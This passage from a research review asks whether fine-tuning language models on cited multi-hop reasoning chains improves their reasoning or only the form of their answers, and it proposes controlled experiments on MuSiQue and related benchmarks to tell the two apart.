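Better search can also raise the score without any change to the model. When Mo and colleagues retrieved 20 candidate passages at each hop and used a second program to choose the best three, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 654 of its own successful chains raised accuracy less, from 48.1% to 51.6%. The same system without fine-tuning scored 51.9% in the main experiment, so the gain from fine-tuning may be only a difference between runs.

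The software around a model matters as much. In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) compared several agent systems built on the same Qwen3-32B model. With a fixed set of passages for each MuSiQue question, exact match was 15.5% in the weakest system and 47.0% in GRASP, which splits a question into smaller ones and gives each to a separate agent. If a study of citation training also changes the prompt or the way a model searches, a gain from those changes could easily be mistaken for an effect of citing.

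### When the answer changes form

Exact match scores can depend heavily on whether a model gives a short answer in the expected wording. In Gu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 1.7% exact match when told to give only the answer and 41.3% when told to think step by step and put the final answer on a separate line after a fixed label. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, where wording does not matter, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 72.7%, so almost all of the 40-point rise in exact match must have come from the form of the answers.

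By contrast, thinking step by step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy from 55.4% to 73.1% but lowered its exact match from 20.7% to 14.8%. Gu and colleagues read its responses and found that the final answer was often buried in long prose. Fine-tuning the model on examples that all ended in a short answer would probably have raised its exact match sharply, whether or not the examples included citations.

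Some developers design their systems to enforce the expected form of answer. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent whose MuSiQue version rejects answers of more than 15 words, non-numeric answers to "when" questions, and names that already appear in the question. It also rejects the answer to an intermediate hop, which would catch a model that stopped at Bon Jovi. These rules can correct a wrong answer without improving the model's reasoning.

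Token F1 allows more variation in wording, but it also gives credit for wrong answers. In the Schmeichel question, "World's Best Defender" scores 0.67 against the reference answer "World's Best Goalkeeper", although it is the mistake the misleading passage was meant to cause. Extra words lower the score when the reference is a name or a date, but can raise it when the reference is a full sentence, as in the contract experiment.

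### What each test setting can show

The same change in score means different things depending on where the model gets its facts. In all three settings below, a change in answer format alone can raise the score or make it collapse.

| Setting | What a gain can show | What a collapse can show | Other causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Better recall, or better combining of facts the model already knew | Lost or missing knowledge; worse reasoning only if the model still answers each hop correctly on its own | Memorised answers; lucky guesses on yes-or-no and two-way questions |
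| Fixed passages with distractors | Better selection and combining of evidence, if the questions block shortcuts | Distraction, difficulty with long prompts, or worse reasoning | Keyword matching; prior knowledge; reference passages that lack the fact |
| Live retrieval | Better searching, reading or reasoning by the system as a whole | An early search that failed and misdirected the later ones, or worse reasoning | Changes to the search program, the number of passages or the agent software |

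## Tests that separate a gain in reasoning from a gain in form

A higher benchmark score after citation fine-tuning is consistent with all three views, so the table lists six experiments for which the views predict different results. "Cited" models are trained on worked chains with citations, and "uncited" models are trained on the same chains without them.

| Test | If training teaches only form | If citing improves reasoning | If steps or rewards improve reasoning |
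|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the citations from the training data (matched control) | Cited and uncited models answer equally well | The cited model answers better | The two answer equally well, and both beat a model trained on bare answers |
| Randomise the citations | Answers no worse | Answers worse | Answers no worse |
| Test on longer chains than in training | Same proportional gain at every length | Gain grows with length, most for the cited model | Gain grows with length, equally for both |
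| Change the subject or the citation format | Most of the gain disappears | Gain carries over, most for the cited model | Gain carries over, equally for both |
| Alter one passage in mid-chain | Answers follow the change no more often than before training | Answers follow it more often, most for the cited model | Answers follow it more often, equally for both |
| Remove one needed passage | The model still answers and still cites something | The cited model abstains most often | Both models abstain more often |

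### Deleting the citations, or making them wrong

To create a matched control, the researcher deletes the citation markers from a set of cited chains and trains a second copy of the model on the remaining text with the same settings. In the Crush Tour chain, this would remove only "(8)", "(17)" and "(19)", leaving the wording of the three steps unchanged. The closest tests so far, in *LongCite*, C2-Cite and *REFACT*, found mostly small differences, not all in the same direction.

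Training models with and without citation rewards allows a similar comparison. Liu and colleagues found that rewarding a model for listing its sources made almost no difference to its answers, but *MCite-RL* (2026) reports a clear effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that cites regions of images. Without any citation rewards, the model's answer accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2% and its citation precision from 36.1% to 20.6%. Removing only the reward for final citations, while keeping the one for intermediate citations, lowered accuracy about as much, to 54.0%. The model cites by cropping part of an image, which may give it a closer look at the evidence. Citing a passage by number doesn't do this, so the result may not apply to text.

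Randomising the citations is a stricter test because it keeps the form intact. The researcher replaces 8, 17 and 19 with numbers drawn at random from the prompt, such as 3, 12 and 5. Each draw has to be independent. If every number were one too high, a model could learn to find the right passage and add one, so the control would still train the model to find the right passages, which it is supposed to avoid.

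Nobody seems to have published a test that corrupts multi-hop citations in the training text, but several studies have corrupted other parts of it. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions through steps that a program could check, including a retrieval step. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers scored highest on one dataset and about the same as the others on two more. Models trained on correct steps were better only at producing correct steps. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such steps as a model's thinking, adds that even the models trained on correct steps often wrote wrong ones before a right answer.

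In mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that shuffling 10% of the tokens in parts of the worked solutions barely lowered accuracy, even though none of the trained model's solutions passed verification.

These results favour the prediction that random citations would do little harm. But the question-answering experiments capped each example at 1,024 tokens, so there was little text to search. Li and colleagues trained on prompts that average about 1,800 words, where practice at finding the right passage could matter much more.

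A randomised version is easiest to interpret alongside an uncited one:

- If correct citations beat both random ones and none, the link to the right passage helps.
- If correct citations do as well as none and random ones do worse, the random numbers were a harmful distraction, and citing has no demonstrated benefit.
- If correct and random citations do equally well and both beat none, marking off each step helps wherever the marker points.

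The versions of the training data should differ only in their citation markers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on a model's synthetic solutions, even ones with wrong final answers, can beat training on correct human-written solutions, apparently because the synthetic text is closer to what the trained model would write itself. So if a teacher model writes new reasoning chains for each version, a difference in style could outweigh any effect of the citations.

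*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) corrupts the reasoning steps and the answer separately, in 10% to 100% of the training data, using six kinds of error at two positions. This produces 361 fine-tuned models, including the uncorrupted baseline. An experiment on citations could usefully copy this design with far fewer models by corrupting the steps and the citation markers separately at two or three levels.

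### What chain length can reveal

A simple model, which is the author's own illustration and not a published result, shows why scores by chain length are useful. Let $f$ be the share of answers in a form the scorer can recognise, $p$ the accuracy on each hop, and $k$ the number of hops. Then

$$\text{score} = f \times p^k.$$

The table gives scores in per cent for a model before training and after two different improvements.

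| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training ($f = 0.70$, $p = 0.80$) | 44.8 | 35.8 | 28.7 |
| Better form ($f = 0.95$, $p = 0.80$) | 60.8 | 48.6 | 38.9 |
| Better reasoning ($f = 0.70$, $p = 0.90$) | 56.7 | 51.0 | 45.9 |

Better form multiplies the score by 1.36 regardless of the number of hops, while better reasoning multiplies it by 1.27 at two hops, 1.42 at three and 1.60 at four. On two-hop questions alone, the improvement in form therefore looks larger.

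The formula assumes that all hops are equally hard and independent, that one wrong hop makes the answer wrong, and that $f$ is the same at every depth. It also treats answers as either right or wrong, so it suits exact match better than token F1. Real hops are not equally hard. When Gu and colleagues tested each hop separately with the correct earlier answers supplied, GPT-5.4, answering directly, scored 85.6%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 66.1%.

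Multiplying these four figures predicts 41.7% on the full multiple-choice questions, but the model scored 49.2%. The same calculation also underestimates the scores of GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning, and of two other models with and without it, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. Lucky guesses could explain the gap. When models had to rely on their own earlier answers, their average error on the fourth hop rose only from 28.3% to 33.0%, so a wrong early step does not always lead to a wrong multiple-choice answer.

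The formula can fail even without distractors. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) gave models only the passages they needed. Accuracy generally fell from two hops to three, but for several models it did not fall further at four.

### The contract results by chain length

Chen and colleagues divide their closed-book contract questions by chain length. These are the token F1 scores, in per cent, on the test set written by Gemini.

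| Chain length | Questions | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hops | 4,308 | 21.61 | 37.32 | 1.73 |
| 4–5 hops | 6,303 | 21.63 | 38.13 | 1.76 |
| 6 or more hops | 10,575 | 21.69 | 39.35 | 1.81 |

The formula does not apply to these figures, because the scores before training are flat across lengths. Even a model that got each hop right 90% of the time should score 27% lower on six hops than on three. The ratio does rise slightly with length, as it would if training had improved reasoning. If the formula applied, the figures would mean that training improved form by about two thirds and accuracy per hop by about 1%.

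Token F1 is barely sensitive to depth on this test. An answer can share many words with the reference whether or not the model has connected the clauses, and the questions may not require every clause in the chain. On the DeepSeek test set, the ratios are 1.94, 1.92 and 1.99, which do not rise steadily. Chen and colleagues warn that the groups may also differ in answer length and difficulty, and they do not treat the larger gain on long chains as proof of better reasoning.

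### Li and colleagues' results by chain length

Exact match on MuSiQue suits the formula better. The table shows the scores of Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Vicuna under three ways of prompting. The group sizes are inferred from the percentages, and the ratio compares cited chains with answers alone.

| Hops | Questions | Answer only | Plain chain | Cited chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
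| Two | 254 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.20 |
| Three | 154 | 27.1 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.32 |
| Four | 92 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 0.85 |

The ratio rises from two hops to three as it would if reasoning had improved. A 9% improvement in accuracy per hop would multiply the score by about 1.19 at two hops and 1.30 at three. At four hops it would multiply the score by 1.41, to about 49%, but the model scored 29.7%.

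Each four-hop score has a standard error of about five points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about seven points and a 95% range from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 8. The true range is probably narrower because both prompts used the same questions. The four-hop group is too small to show that citing hurts on long chains, but it gives some evidence against a steady gain per hop. The model's training data also included only about 50 four-hop chains.

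The citations probably don't explain the pattern, because the ratios of cited to plain chains are all close to 1 (1.03, 1.01 and 0.93). Detecting a real difference would take much larger groups. If cited and uncited models disagreed on 30% of the questions, it would take over 900 four-hop questions to detect a five-point difference 80% of the time.

Neither study reserved any chain length for testing. A proper test would train on chains of two or three hops and reserve the four-hop questions. Researchers would also have to count the steps in each answer, because a model trained only on two-step examples might learn to stop after two steps. They should also check that the steps are valid, since *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that the gap between right answers and valid working widened on problems harder than those in training. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of right answers came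 with invalid working, even though the models had trained on valid examples.

### Measuring form directly

Researchers can also estimate part of $f$ by counting how often answers follow the required template. Liu and colleagues report this rate for their template with a list of sources. On MuSiQue, training with all their rewards raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rate from 61.8% to 97.6%, a factor of 1.58. Its exact match rose from 21.75% to 32.05%, a factor of 1.47. Because the first factor is larger, better form could account for the entire gain in exact match. The 7-billion-parameter model already followed the template almost every time, so better adherence to it explains almost none of that model's 24-point gain.

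This estimate is rough because it ignores wording and because the scorer evidently accepted some answers that broke the template. With the answer-only template, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model followed the format on 25.4% of all MuSiQue questions but answered 31.55% of all questions correctly. Comparing exact match with a judge that scores meaning would catch more of the effect of form.

### Changing the subject or the format

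Researchers test transfer by giving the fine-tuned model questions on another subject, or by keeping the questions and replacing the passage numbers with letters or titles. A model that has learned to find evidence should adapt to new labels if the prompt explains them. The contract models failed a related test. They almost stopped citing when Chen and colleagues added source text to the prompt.

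The closed-book transfer test on MuSiQue was unlikely to detect better reasoning. Exact match rose from 3.13% (47 of 1,500 questions) to 3.20% (48) for one model and 3.40% (51) for the other. A better test would supply passages containing invented facts, so that the models had the information they needed but could not answer from memory.

### Altering a passage in mid-chain

Suppose a researcher edits passage 17 so that Bon Jovi's label is the fictional Harbour Records, and adds a passage that gives that label's genre as folk. A model that works through the chain should write the new label, cite the new passage and answer "folk", while one that picks the most common genre in the prompt will still answer "jazz". If the second step changes but the answer doesn't, the model did not use the chain it wrote.

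Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, ran a related test on models fine-tuned on worked chains. The example they print has a passage number after each factual step. They edited the evidence, the question or the chain, then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the step, chain or answer that matched the edit. They also checked whether the model switched back when given the original input.

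Plain SFT reportedly raised the rate of correct switching by about 30 points when the question changed and 12 points when the chain changed. It added only about 1.4 points when the evidence changed, probably because the untrained models already followed the evidence in most cases. The test compares ready-made outputs, so it doesn't show what a model would write unaided.

Chu and colleagues also had each model write its own chains. The table gives MuSiQue results, in per cent, before and after plain SFT. A chain is complete if it addresses the question and establishes the model's answer.

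| Model | Right answers | All steps supported | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.3 → 70.1 | 43.1 → 81.3 | 71.8 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 72.3 | 58.4 → 82.2 | 79.6 → 63.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.4 → 75.2 | 30.2 → 86.1 | 65.5 → 65.6 |

A language model graded the answers by meaning, so wording can explain little of the gain in correct answers. This is good evidence that SFT on worked chains can teach more than form. But the experiment had no control trained without citations, so it can't show what the citations contributed.

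The last column shows why a chain should not be judged by its steps alone. In one example, an untrained Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer that would receive a full citation score. It correctly cited four passages to establish that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but then named *Please Give* as the film whose director was born first.

Chu and colleagues also trained models to change the right step, chain or answer when its input changed. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue to 81–84%, compared with 74–76% for supervised fine-tuning on the same original and edited examples.

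### Removing a passage

Without passage 17, the remaining passages don't connect Bon Jovi to the genre of his band's label. A model that relies on the passages should then decline to answer, if the instructions allow it, while one that has learned only the form of a cited answer will probably answer anyway and cite other passages.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took the questions a model had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one hop at a time, and calculated how often the model then failed to give the right answer. As a control, they removed the same amount of irrelevant text. The table shows percentages averaged across three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with all the passages.

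| Dataset | Accuracy with all passages | Irrelevant text removed | One hop's evidence removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

Nearly three quarters of right answers on MuSiQue stayed right when a passage that the question supposedly needs was removed. A model could therefore gain many points on these datasets without getting better at connecting passages. But as with the test for disconnected reasoning, a right answer without the passage does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because it may have memorized the missing fact. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show which hops a model used internally.

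They then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to keep models from answering from memory or through shortcuts. In their example, a fictional man's son wrote one manuscript and his nephew wrote another, and the two are in different museums. A question about the son's manuscript therefore has a complete but wrong chain of evidence, through the nephew's manuscript, alongside the right one. The models answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly with all the evidence, and removing the evidence for one hop eliminated 94.4% of correct answers.

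A test on 73 of the questions separates the effects of the two changes. With invented names and rewritten evidence, the share of right answers lost rose from 23% to 58%, which suggests that the models had filled many of the gaps from memory. Adding the competing chains raised it to 91%, so the models had also been choosing the only plausible candidate.

Removing every passage is a weaker test. When *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* did this, accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero and most models answered "Unanswerable". The paper concludes that the models rely on the documents and not on memory. But a model that is allowed to answer "Unanswerable" may do so even when it could answer from memory. A prompt with no passages also makes the lack of evidence obvious, whereas the model has to detect the gap when only passage 17 is missing.

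Failed searches also remove evidence, but their effect is hard to separate from that of question difficulty. Mo and colleagues report that accuracy on MuSiQue was 68.7% on questions with no hop flagged as lacking its fact and 8.5% on questions with four flagged hops. Only four-hop questions can have four flagged hops, so some of that gap reflects harder questions.

### Cheap tests and a decisive combination

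Splitting existing results by chain length takes almost no work. Changing the citation format, or altering or removing a passage, requires only editing the prompts and testing the model again. Testing took Li and colleagues about 30 minutes per dataset on one graphics processor. These tests can show how a model behaves, but not that citations in its training caused the behaviour.

Only new training runs can separate a gain in reasoning from a gain in form, and they are feasible for small models. Li and colleagues needed at most 14 hours on eight processors to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, training four versions three times each would take at most about 1,350 processor-hours, compared with roughly 2,400 for all of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

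The four versions would use the same questions, one with bare answers, one with uncited chains, one with correctly cited chains and one with randomly cited chains. Training would cover two- and three-hop questions, and the test would use at least 900 four-hop questions with invented names and competing chains. The researchers would score answers for meaning as well as exact match, then alter or remove one passage in each question. No published study seems to combine all of this.

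The evidence that citing improves reasoning would be strong if the correctly cited version gave the most right answers, its lead grew with chain length, and its answers changed to match the altered passages most often. If the three versions with chains did equally well and all beat the version with bare answers, the written steps would explain the gain. If the cited version led only on exact match and the lead disappeared when a judge compared meanings, the citations would have improved only the form of the answers.
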